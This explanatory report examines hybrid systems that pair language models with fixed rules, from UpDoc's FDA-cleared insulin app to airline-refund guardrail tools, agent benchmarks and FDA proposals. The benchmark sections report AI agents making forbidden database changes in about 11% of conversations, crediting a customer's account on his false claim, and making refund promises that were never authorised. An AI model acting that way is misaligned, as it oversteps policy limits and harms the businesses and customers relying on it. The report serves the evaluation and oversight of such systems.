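Suppose a patient says, "I was 145 this morning, I took my 20 units last night and I feel fine." The agent has to extract a glucose reading, the dose taken and the lack of symptoms. The clinical part then applies the clinician's plan, which specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range and the rule for adjusting the dose. The agent tells the patient the result. Patients can also type their readings or connect a glucose meter.

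By default, one adjustment can't change the dose by more than 20%, though the clinician can set a different limit. Increases come three to ten days apart, depending on the insulin. Decreases can happen daily, and repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

If the patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the app follows the plan, which may call for a different dose or a lock. During a lock, the app blocks any dose increase and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Any symptom the plan doesn't cover also causes a lock. This is a better default than the one in Noora Health's triage, where no rule applied to the overdue mother because her complaint wasn't on the list. But the agent must still recognise "a bit wobbly" as a symptom, which is the same coding problem as in Infermedica's hybrid.

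UpDoc's handling of invalid data is less clear. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, says in its summary of the device that the app also locks when data don't comply with the protocol, but the FDA's documents describe locks only for symptoms.

Neither the summary nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model or uses the term "artificial intelligence". The description of UpDoc as the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models" comes from a press release that UpDoc (2026) issued six months after the clearance. When the release came out, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) noted that it might refer to a newer clearance that the FDA had yet to publish. Two law firm publications, McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe's *The Weekly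 Inference*, later connected the release to the December decision.

The FDA warns that public summaries leave out most of what a company may submit, so its reviewers may well have examined the model. These omissions also make it hard to check whether UpDoc was the first device to contain a language model. The FDA compiles its list of AI devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in those summaries, and in July 2025 it had only promised to explore ways of tagging devices that contain language models. An earlier device could contain one without anyone outside the company and the FDA knowing.

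### The equivalence argument

UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For the comparison, it chose d-Nav, Hygieia's insulin-dosing app. Both are prescription products that calculate the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes from recent glucose readings, the current dose and a target, and both limit how far a dose can change at once. UpDoc adds voice and chat, and also takes account of symptoms. The company argued that its tests showed these differences raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness.

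Those tests covered the software, its cybersecurity, and how well people could use it. The summary's entire entry on clinical evidence is "No clinical testing was performed." The FDA accepted the argument 85 days after receiving the application. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator, under a regulation originally meant for calculators that predict lung function.

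The argument is reasonable for the dosing algorithm. Doctors have long given patients written rules for adjusting their own insulin, and Nayak and colleagues cite several studies in which this was safe and effective. In a pilot study of the older app, d-Nav, doctors changed only two of the 1,734 doses it prescribed (NIH, 2024). *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance* (Muoio) reports a later randomized trial with 181 patients. Because d-Nav uses its own algorithm, the d-Nav results don't support every plan a clinician might enter into UpDoc.

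The argument is much weaker for the conversation. Patients enter readings in d-Nav with a keypad or through a connected meter, so its record provides no evidence about spoken numbers. UpDoc's usability studies are the only published support for the conversation. The FDA's reviewers concluded from them that people could use the app without errors that might compromise safety. But the decision summary doesn't give the number of participants or how often the app recorded spoken readings wrongly. Study participants may also speak more clearly than someone who has just woken up.

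AI devices are often cleared without a trial. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reported that only 34 of 1,357 authorized AI devices had links to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated three of them on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

### Changes approved in advance

If a company changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to submit the device for another review. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve some changes in advance. The Federal Register (2024) notice on plans for AI software says a plan should describe the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what effects they could have.

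The FDA's decision summary announces six categories of change for UpDoc but lists five:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and definitions | Target range, number of readings averaged, maximum dose, what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins |
| Dosing features | Adjusting doses for carbohydrates in a meal |
| Interface | Instructions in Spanish or Mandarin, a new layout |
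| Ways of entering data | A new glucose monitor, Apple's health app, voice commands |

Every change under UpDoc's plan must leave the dosing logic deterministic and pass all the planned tests, and the company must tell users about it. A significant change outside the plan needs a new submission, and selling the device without one would be illegal. NEDA had no comparable protection when Cass upgraded Tessa. A plan like UpDoc's would not have covered a feature that generated its own answers about food.

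UpDoc's list doesn't include replacing the language model. The models that Woebot used in its 2023 trial are already out of service, so UpDoc will probably have to replace its model more than once. The company would have to judge whether each replacement was significant enough to require a new submission.

Some changes on the list could also affect how accurately the app records what people say. The plan treats translated instructions as an interface change. If UpDoc held the conversation in Spanish too, it would have to distinguish "ochenta" (80) from "ciento ochenta" (180), and tests in English would not show that it could.

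The plan requires data from new sources to match manually entered data exactly. Testers can check this for a connected meter by comparing two files. Speech can't meet the same standard, because people can say a number in endless ways.

### When 80 becomes 180

There are good reasons to keep the dose in a fixed rule. In *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, Hughes (2026) reported that Doximity found many dosing errors in general-purpose models, though Doximity sells a competing tool. Innolitics argues that with the rule in place, the main danger is that the model will extract the wrong facts from the conversation.

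Suppose a man takes 20 units of insulin a day and has a target blood sugar range of 80 to 130. His plan uses a rule invented for this example. Every three days, the algorithm checks that morning's reading. It lowers the dose by 10% if the reading is below 80, raises it by 10% if the reading is above 130, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

One morning his reading is 80, and he says, "It was one-eighty last week, but it's eighty today." The app transcribes every word correctly, but the model picks the wrong number and records 180. The algorithm calculates

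20 × 1.10 = 22 units

The correct dose was still 20 units. Suppose each extra unit lowers his morning reading by 4 points, another invented figure. Three days later his reading is 72. If the app records this correctly, the algorithm cuts the dose by 10%, back to about 20, and little harm is done. If the app makes a similar mistake and records 172, the dose rises to about 24 units and his reading falls to 64, low enough to need treatment. The rule can therefore recover from an isolated error, but not from one that recurs because of someone's accent or way of speaking.

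Several checks could help:

| Check | Would it prevent the first increase? |
|---|---|
| Reading the number back | Yes, if he notices the mistake |
| Rejecting readings below 20 or above 600 | No, because 180 is plausible |
| Querying a jump of more than 60 points | Yes if his previous reading was 85, no if it was 150 |
| Averaging three readings | Often |
| Limiting each change to 20% | No, because the increase is 10% |
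| Setting a maximum of 40 units | No, because it takes effect only once the dose has doubled |
| Locking when he reports symptoms | No, because he feels fine |
| Taking the reading from a connected meter | Yes, because he doesn't have to say it |

Averaging helps because an error of 100 points in one of n readings moves the average by only 100/n points. If his other two readings were 85 and 90, the recorded average would be 118 and the dose would stay the same. If they were 105 and 115, the recorded average would be 133 and the dose would rise, even though the true average was 100. With seven readings, the error would move the average by only 14 points. The number of readings averaged is one of the defaults that UpDoc may change without another submission, so a routine adjustment could noticeably change how much a wrong reading affects the average.

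Reading the number back is the most useful check for speech, but the app has to take that number from the database. If the model composes the question from the conversation, it could say "80" while the database holds 180. Patients who hear the same question every morning will also start saying yes without listening, much as Erica's customers may tap through a confirmation screen. The app could instead ask patients to type the reading whenever it is about to raise the dose. At the trial's rate of 7.3 changes in eight weeks, that would add less than one step a week.

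The most dangerous error would be to record a blood sugar of 50 as 150. UpDoc can tell someone with low blood sugar to eat something sweet, but a recorded 150 wouldn't trigger that advice, and the example rule would raise the dose. The symptom lock might prevent the increase, since a blood sugar of 50 often makes people shaky or confused. But some people don't notice these symptoms, and a confused person may not report them.

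The FDA's documents confirm that UpDoc has dose limits, symptom locks and connections to meters. They don't describe a read-back or a check for sudden jumps. They mention a clinician's review after repeated decreases but not after repeated increases, which this kind of error would produce. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that doctors still double-check the system. That should catch some errors, but a doctor who opens the portal will also see 180 and may find the increase reasonable.

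UpDoc could measure how often it records spoken readings wrongly by asking patients with connected meters to also say their readings aloud. The meter would supply the correct number, and running both numbers through the algorithm would show which errors changed a dose. Even if 3,000 readings from different people contained no errors, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, or ten wrong entries a day among 10,000 daily users, before any other check caught them. A connected meter avoids the problem, and some products require one. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) describes an app cleared in September 2026 that adjusts insulin doses using data from a continuous glucose monitor.

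### Where the design fits

Insulin titration suits this design unusually well because it depends on a few numbers, doctors already have rules for it, and the next reading shows whether the last change was too large. Nayak and colleagues suggest high blood pressure and heart failure as other candidates, and both involve regular measurements at home. Therapy is a poor fit because nobody can write a rule that determines the right reply to someone who feels worthless.

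Triage is harder because patients arrive with complaints that nobody listed in advance. UpDoc can reasonably lock whenever a patient reports an unfamiliar symptom, because its patients already have a diagnosis and a clinician. A triage tool that did the same would send a large share of its users to a doctor and be little help in deciding who needed one.

The FDA cleared UpDoc's product to give insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, but the company wants to do much more. Its press release describes software that arranges laboratory tests, and Vakili talks about starting and stopping medicines and treating any chronic disease. Steptoe expects later companies to let the model decide a little more with each product they bring to the FDA.

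UpDoc's next project may do so. In September 2026 ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, chose the company as one of three to develop AI agents for heart failure. In UpDoc's design, a rules system built by clinicians will check every action the agent proposes against approved protocols. This may offer less protection than the insulin app, where the rule calculates the dose. A protocol might allow two changes to a patient's medicines when only one is right for that patient, and the check would approve either one.

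ADVOCATE should produce stronger evidence, though. Pennic (2026) reported in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* that the 39-month plan includes comparisons with cardiologists and prospective clinical trials under FDA rules for investigational devices. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. Those trials could test the conversation and the rules together, which no published trial of the insulin app appears to have done.

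## Guardrail software and how well it performs

UpDoc's makers designed their safeguards for a single task. A company that wants a hybrid system for customer service can instead start from general-purpose guardrail software, such as Rasa's CALM, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks or Salesforce's Agentforce. Each of these products can use fixed rules instead of the language model for some decisions, but they all still need a model to work out what the customer means.

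A refund request shows how they differ. Suppose a woman writes to an airline, "My train broke down and I missed my flight. Can I have my money back?" The airline doesn't refund people who didn't take a flight that operated, with a few exceptions, such as passengers its staff refused to let on board. A broken-down train isn't an exception, so the right answer is no.

### Turning messages into commands

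*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) presents CALM as an alternative to intent-based assistants. Intent classifiers have trouble with messages like "I lost my wallet", which could call for blocking a card or replacing it. They also usually interpret each message without the earlier conversation, so they perform badly when a customer answers "sadly" when asked whether she is flying economy.

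In CALM, a language model reads the whole conversation and translates the latest message into commands from a list of seven. The commands can start a workflow, cancel one, fill in a value, ask the customer to choose between workflows, look up information, make small talk, or transfer the customer to a person. For the woman's message, the model should produce StartFlow(refund). Ordinary software then runs the developer-written refund workflow, which asks for her booking number, finds that the flight operated without her and that no exception applies, and sends a prewritten refusal.

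The model can't approve the refund, because no command does that. It also can't skip a step or rewrite the workflow. Bocklisch and colleagues say this makes it impossible for a malicious user to override the business logic. That seems right about the steps, but the model still supplies some of the values the steps use. If the workflow requires the woman's reason for not traveling and the model records "denied boarding", the software will pay her, much as UpDoc's algorithm would act on a wrong blood-sugar reading. The airline can avoid this by taking the reason from its boarding records.

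CALM has two optional features, and its output is no longer closed when either is on. One uses a language model to rephrase prewritten replies to fit the conversation better, but Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the new version may not keep the exact meaning. For example, a rephrased version of "We can't refund your fare, but you can claim back the airport tax" might leave out the tax. The other feature lets a model compose answers from documents. An airline that wants every sentence approved in advance has to leave both off.

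Rasa's engineers tested CALM on 71 written conversations about a travel-rewards bank account. An assistant built with CALM and GPT-4 passed 95.8% of them, while an intent-based assistant that took more lines of code and data passed 47.9%. But the engineers had used the same conversations as a guide while building both assistants, and the conversations varied what customers did, such as changing their minds halfway, rather than how they phrased things. The result is good evidence that CALM handles corrections and interruptions better, but weak evidence about how often it would misread real customers.

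### Programmable dialogue rules

NeMo Guardrails leaves more to the model. Developers write their rules in a language called Colang, and the toolkit sits between the customer and the model. It handles a message in three stages (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023, *NeMo Guardrails*). First, the model writes a short label for the message, such as "ask for refund after missed flight", guided by similar examples from a database. Next, the toolkit looks for a rule that covers this label. The airline's rule might make the next step "refuse and explain the policy". Finally, the model writes the refusal.

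If the label matches a rule, the rule determines the next step. But the model can write any label, whereas an intent has to come from a fixed list. If it writes "complain about train" and no rule covers that, the model chooses the next step, and it might express sympathy and offer a refund. An unrecognised request therefore gives the model more freedom, while in UpDoc an unfamiliar symptom blocks any dose increase. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the toolkit's effectiveness depends closely on how well it finds similar examples.

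Even when the toolkit picks the right rule, the model writes the reply, so a refusal could come out as "we'll see what we can do", which the woman might reasonably take as a yes.

The toolkit also has safety filters, which use a language model to judge whether a message or reply is acceptable. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the filters for messages and replies together blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones. Without the filters, the model refused 93% of the harmful requests. Rebedea and colleagues had picked the requests that people rated most harmful, which were probably easier to recognise than borderline ones. A separate filter, which checks whether a reply follows from a source text, was correct about 80% of the time. The three stages roughly tripled the time and cost of each reply.

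These figures are three years old, and today's models would probably do better. Rebedea and colleagues also recommended combining the toolkit with other protections whenever possible, especially for safety, and that advice still seems sound.

Some newer filters read a company's written policy and judge each exchange against it. *LPG* (2026) reports that reordering the rules changed the accuracy of fast versions of these filters by up to 7.4 percentage points, so an airline could make its refund rule less effective just by moving it down the page. Filters that reason in writing before giving a verdict were more accurate but took more than ten times as long, which is a problem for live chat.

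### Checking answers against a policy in logic

The company's own chatbot handles the conversation, and Amazon's tool checks its replies. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how the tool works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Before launch, a language model translates the company's policy into logical rules, which experts can inspect and correct. One rule might be that if a flight operated and the passenger didn't travel, the passenger isn't eligible for a refund unless an exception applies.

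Suppose the airline's chatbot drafts the answer, "Yes, you can have a refund." Three language models each translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. The premises are that the flight operated and that the woman missed it because of her train, and the conclusion is that she is eligible. A program called a solver then works out what follows from the rules and the premises. Its main verdicts are:

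| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the conclusion |
| Invalid | They imply the opposite |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false, depending on facts nobody has stated |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |

The chatbot's draft answer to the woman is invalid. The tool reports this and lists the rules that make it invalid, and the airline's software can then have the chatbot try again or pass her to an employee. If the three translations differ in meaning, the tool by default reports the answer as ambiguous.

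A solver can catch errors that a model misses. In one example from the paper, a pensioner with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park, and a chatbot says no. Two of Anthropic's models judged this answer correct. The solver found that the pensioner could get in for about $35.34 by first buying discounted credits.

The solver's reasoning is as reliable as a mathematical proof, but it starts from translations made by language models. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, the automatic translation recorded that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated never get refunds, although a later part of the policy makes exceptions. When the chatbot correctly told a passenger that being denied boarding entitled them to a refund, the tool returned "impossible" and displayed the two conflicting rules. This failure is useful because someone who reads the rules can see what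 to fix.

People then spent several hours correcting the rules. Before the corrections, the tool approved 2 of the 18 test statements it should have rejected and 11 of the 44 it should have approved. Afterwards, it wrongly approved none of the 18 and correctly approved 20 of the 44. The improvement is encouraging, but the people making the corrections had access to about two-thirds of the statements. Even if all 18 had been new to them, approving none would be compatible with a true error rate of about 15%.

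### What 99% means

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in its launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The closest figure in An and colleagues' paper is a "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning the tool wrongly approved an answer in 0.6% of all its decisions. A tool that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100%, so they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the tool approved, which was 14.9%.

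Their main test used 563 questions and answers about policy documents, each checked three times. The researchers didn't correct the automatically translated rules beforehand.

| Method | Unsupported answers approved | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's tool, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's tool, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| One language model as judge | 6.3% | 35.4% |
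| The same judge with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistency between repeated answers | 21.1% | 86.3% |

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 draft answers, of which 9,500 are correct and 500 are wrong. At its measured rates, the tool would approve about 1,420 of the correct answers and 9 of the wrong ones. About 0.6% of the approved answers would be wrong, compared with 5% of the drafts. But about 8,080 correct answers would fail the check, and the company would have to revise them or give them to staff.

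That might suit a bank that treats approval as permission to skip a human review, but it would be much less suitable for an airline handling thousands of simple questions. An and colleagues created most of the unsupported answers by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a condition, so the error rates could differ for mistakes that chatbots make in practice.

With policies from six businesses, asking the chatbot to revise its answers raised the share that the tool approved from 9% to 46% over three rounds. But the tool could approve a wrong answer in any round, so the risk grows with each one, and a company should measure errors after the last. A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and every revision needs another check.

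Some refund decisions don't fit this method. If the woman had missed her flight because her father had just died, the airline might want to make an exception that its policy doesn't mention, and an employee would have to decide. AWS acknowledges that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations and isn't suitable for subjective decisions.

The tool also checks what a chatbot says, which doesn't help if the chatbot has already paid a refund. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that applies proofs to actions instead. When an agent proposes to issue a refund, the software checks whether a reviewed policy allows it, given trusted records and what has happened so far. The guarantee depends on the quality of the written policy and the records. It still seems better to base a proof on these than on the customer's conversation, because an airline's records are usually more reliable than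 a model's account of what someone typed.

### Scripted steps inside an agent

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents, in which a language model holds conversations and also chooses and carries out actions. In earlier versions, the model made every decision as it went along, which Salesforce now says left "no guaranteed path through the workflow". A developer could tell the model to verify customers before discussing their orders, but nobody could guarantee that it would do so every time (Shrivastava, 2026, *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals*).

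Salesforce responded with Agent Script, which lets developers script some steps and leave others to the model. *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) gives order refunds as an example of a task that needs strict, predictable steps. For the woman who missed her flight, a script could verify her identity, look up her booking, apply the eligibility rule, and let the model issue a refund only if the rule allowed it. The model would handle the conversation around those steps.

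If the developer writes the script this way, the agent can't pay the refund before checking her identity and eligibility. It could still tell her that her money is on its way, because a script that controls the agent's actions doesn't automatically control what it promises. The airline may then have to honour the promise or spend time explaining why it won't. The safest remedy is to have the script send a fixed sentence with the outcome and let the model talk about other things.

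The refund script can only offer protection if it runs. A component called the Agent Router sends each request to a specialised part of the agent. If it sent the woman's message to a part that handles travel disruption and can issue refunds under looser instructions, the refund script would not run. A company can still enforce the eligibility rule by putting it inside the refund action, so that it applies whichever part of the agent issues the refund.

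Olfa Kharrat, a product director at Salesforce, describes six levels of control in Agentforce. At the first level, the model chooses actions without instructions. The next five levels use instructions, reference material, stored variables, fixed actions and Agent Script, in that order. Two companies could therefore both say they use Agentforce even if one has fixed its refund procedure and the other has only described it in a prompt. A buyer or regulator would need to ask which steps the script enforces.

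Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same agent with and without Agent Script. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) is a broader test of agents that handle customer records, with 555 tasks. An agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every check that applies, such as taking the right actions in the right order and leaving protected records alone. Sixteen systems had success rates between 64.3% and 83.6%.

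### Getting it right every time

Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, developed tau-bench, the best-known test of whether agents follow company policy. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a simulated database. At the end, software compares the records with the correct ones. If a customer asks for a refund that policy doesn't allow, the correct records usually show no refund, regardless of how politely the agent handled the request.

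The test's main measure of reliability is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent gets a task right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), its chance of succeeding for all eight customers with the same request (k = 8) is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so it would fail at least one of them 57% of the time. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) introduces Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which also grades the final records and requires twenty successes in a row. An agent would need to succeed in about 99.7% of attempts to have a 95% chance of meeting that requirement.

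A fully repeatable script has the same pass^k score for every k, because it either passes a task every time or fails it every time. Pass^k is therefore a convenient measure of how much repeatability a company loses when it replaces a script with an agent.

Scores on the older parts of the test are now high. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% in LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* ranking and 91.9% in its *Tau2 Retail* ranking. If every retail task had the same chance of success, the model would succeed in all eight of eight attempts at a task (pass^8) only about 51% of the time.

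Banking has proved much harder for agents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with 698 documents about its products and procedures. Its 97 tasks include opening accounts, replacing cards and disputing payments. On average, a task requires 19 documents and nearly ten actions. Sierra added it because most tests give an agent all the information it needs, whereas real companies spread their rules across manuals and catalogues. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but under the bank's rules and given the card's recent transactions, the agent should cancel it.

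The best result was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2. Even with exactly the documents they needed, agents scored at most 39.7%, a result from Claude Opus 4.5, so finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores are probably out of date. The tasks are also more complicated than most things people ask a bank. Still, the results support the caution of banks that kept language models away from payments in early 2026.

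The best pass^4 was 13.4%, from a version of GPT-5.2 that succeeded in 24.7% of single attempts. If all tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded four times in a row only 0.247⁴ ≈ 0.4% of the time. The much higher figure shows that the agent could do some tasks fairly dependably and others hardly ever. A company could give the agent the dependable tasks and keep the rest for staff or fixed workflows. An average score doesn't identify the dependable tasks, so the company would have to test each kind of request repeatedly.

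Shi and colleagues also looked at why agents failed. In about 4% of cases, they trusted the customer too much. One simulated customer claimed the bank had approved all of his disputes, and many agents credited his account even though the system had just shown them that a dispute was still under review. In about 5%, agents did things in the wrong order, such as opening a dispute before requesting a higher credit limit, which the bank refuses while a dispute is pending. A fixed workflow could prevent both kinds of error. But more failures came from careless searching and unwarranted assumptions (23%) and from wrongly combining the rules of several products (14.5%). A workflow prevents those only if a developer has already worked out the right answer.

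### A judge that misses forbidden actions

A live service has no answer key, so companies often ask a language model to read the transcript and judge whether the agent behaved correctly. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this practice on 2,160 conversations from the airline and retail parts of tau-bench. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it reassessed a conversation, but it agreed with the official scoring on only 56.2% of conversations.

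The judge did worst on the errors that matter most for refunds. In 11 conversations the agent made a database change that the policy forbade, and the judge passed at least 10 of them, even when given the policy. A stronger judge passed six. A simple rule that used no language model caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did. The benchmark specifies whether a change should have happened. A live airline would need to determine this from its own eligibility rules, which is feasible for refunds and much harder for open-ended complaints.

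Without extra safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations. Im added "gates" to verify the agent's actions, correct them or stop the conversation safely, but the gates didn't reduce the rate significantly and also rejected valid requests. A likely reason is that the summary of evidence the gates received left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. An airline that installs a similar check should first make sure the check receives the facts an employee would need to make the same decision.

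### Two filters are less than twice as good

Developers often respond to an imperfect filter by adding another. Suppose two filters look for messages from customers who may harm themselves, and each misses 5%. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

In general, the second number has to be the share of messages the second filter misses among those that the first has already missed. These are likely to be the hardest messages, such as a vague remark or one in a language the developers didn't test. If the second filter misses 60% of them, both filters together miss

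0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3%

This is 12 times the first answer, and most of the expected benefit has disappeared.

The test of Amazon's tool shows how large this effect can be. One language-model judge wrongly approved 6.3% of the unsupported answers. If three such judges made independent errors, all three would approve only about 0.025% of those answers. When An and colleagues required three judgments to agree, the rate fell only to 5.4%. In Amazon's own tool, requiring three translations to agree lowered the rate more, from 4.8% to 1.8%, but independent errors would have lowered it to about 0.01%. The three translations use the same logical version of the policy, so a mistake in that version can affect all of them.

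A second filter is therefore most useful if it works differently from the first. Im's results suggest that, for refunds, a database rule and a language model make a better pair than two language models. A developer can measure how much a second filter adds by running it on the dangerous messages the first one missed, if there are enough of them for a meaningful estimate. Determined users can also get past filters that do well on ordinary messages.

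### When most alarms are false

Filters also raise false alarms, which can greatly outnumber true ones when dangerous messages are rare. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter detects 95% of dangerous messages but also flags 2% of safe ones. In 100,000 messages, it would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag 1,998 of the 99,900 safe ones, which is about 21 false alarms for each true one.

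Better detection would hardly lower the ratio of false alarms to true ones. With the 99% detection and 2% false alarms that NeMo Guardrails achieved in its 2023 test, there would still be about 20 false alarms for each true one. That test used equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests, which hides the problem, much as Verily's mostly urgent cases would. With 95% detection, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1% to get one false alarm for each true one.

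Adding a second, equally good filter can reduce either misses or false alarms, depending on how the two filters are combined, but reducing one increases the other. The figures below are for the same 100,000 messages and assume the filters' errors are independent, which is optimistic.

| When the system raises an alarm | Dangerous messages missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| One filter flags the message | 5 | 1,998 |
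| Either of two filters flags it | 0.25 | 3,956 |
| Both filters flag it | 9.75 | 40 |

The right choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system adds a helpline number to its reply, a false alarm takes up a few seconds of a safe customer's time, so it makes sense to act when either filter flags the message. If the system ends the conversation, acting on either filter would cut customers off after nearly 4% of safe messages. Sending alarms to staff is a middle course, but it takes a lot of staff time. Even with one filter, a service that receives 100,000 messages a day would produce about 2,100 alarms a day, which would take staff about 35 hours to read at a minute each.

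## The FDA's proposals for judging generative devices

A company that wants to sell a generative system as a medical device in the United States has to satisfy the FDA, whereas companies that sell guardrail software mostly choose their own tests. The FDA is still deciding which tests to require. In November 2025 it asked an advisory committee about a hypothetical therapy chatbot. In August 2026 it suggested assessing generative devices roughly the way doctors are assessed, with exams first and observed practice afterwards. The suggested tests would cover several things that scripts used to guarantee, but none is required yet, and the FDA has not authorized any chatbot for mental health care.

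### A prescription chatbot for depression

The Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss a hypothetical product. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a patient with major depression who has tearful spells as stress mounts and keeps turning down therapy, but is willing to try an app. A doctor prescribes the product, a chatbot that uses a large language model to imitate a conversation with a therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home.

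The committee thought such a chatbot could bring treatment to people sooner, particularly in rural areas. It worried that the model might invent facts or miss a cue that a human therapist would notice. It therefore wanted a doctor to examine the patient first, since drug use or a metabolic condition can cause similar symptoms. It also wanted the doctor to agree on a plan in case the patient got worse. Developers could also add a single-tap button for reaching help, much like Therabot's.

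The committee wanted trials to enroll participants who resemble real patients and to count missed warning signs as well as adverse events. It doubted that a waiting list was a good comparison. For a chatbot that worked without a clinician, it wanted independent researchers to run long trials, and it discussed asking for evidence that the chatbot did as well as one with human involvement. Published trials fall well short of this. Therabot's trial used a waiting list as its comparison, Woebot's lasted two weeks, and both excluded people at high risk of suicide.

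After release, the company would keep collecting the same kinds of data as in its trials, such as changes in patients' symptoms, and the prescribing doctor could see how the patient used the chatbot. The label would explain that the chatbot is not a human therapist, what it is for, who may prescribe it, how its makers tested it and where to turn in a crisis. Several members thought information about the underlying model would also be useful. This could matter because a company that names its model on the label can't replace it without notice, and NEDA had no such notice when Cass upgraded Tessa.

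The FDA then asked about versions that patients could buy without a prescription, or that would diagnose depression as well as treat it, handle several conditions, or treat children. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, reported that panel members seemed shocked by the questions and were sometimes lost for words. They were more comfortable with a chatbot for mild symptoms than with one for moderate or severe depression. For patients aged 21 or under, they wanted large controlled trials and a device developed specifically for each age group.

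Public Citizen's Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, urged the FDA to require at least two randomized trials, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills (2026). Two good trials could show whether a chatbot relieves depression, but they would provide poor evidence about rare, serious harms. If 600 people used the chatbot across both trials and none was seriously harmed, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as one user in 200, by the rule of three.

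### Placing a device on the grid

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, starts from how much harm a device could do. The FDA would score each function of a device on two scales, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

One scale measures how independently the function acts. At the lowest level, it gives information, such as a heart-disease risk score, without recommending anything. The higher levels are, in order, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other scale runs from limited to severe consequences if the output is wrong. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department ranks high. Among functions that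 act alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Developers would find it hard to argue that a product belongs in a lower-risk place on the grid. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make advice less directive. The FDA might treat a function as riskier if patients use it, because patients can't check the output. It would also judge a chatbot on how conversations develop in realistic use, since a conversation that starts with general information can end with the chatbot telling someone what to do.

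Here is one way to place a triage assistant and an unsupervised therapy chatbot:

| Product and situation | Activity | Consequences of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Triage assistant, poison ivy rash | Directs action | Limited |
| Triage assistant, chest pain | Directs action | Severe |
| Therapy chatbot, gratitude exercise | Directs action, or acts alone | Limited |
| Therapy chatbot, suicidal user | Directs action, or acts alone | Severe |

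Neither developer can choose which situation comes up, so both products belong near the severe end. The therapy chatbot is harder to place on the activity scale because its developer could argue that it only suggests exercises. It arguably acts alone, though, since in therapy the conversation is the treatment, and no clinician approves a reply before the patient reads it. A prescription doesn't change that, and it is unclear whether having staff read replies afterwards, as with Therabot, would count as supervision.

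This ambiguity supports a complaint in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, likes the idea of the grid but thinks companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a product on it, so it asked for objective criteria and worked examples. It also objected to treating functions for patients as riskier by default, because a tool that gathers information for a future appointment is very different from one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The two tools do differ, but the activity scale already separates them. The FDA is concerned about whether users can spot a mistake, and patients often can't when a tool tells them to change a dose immediately.

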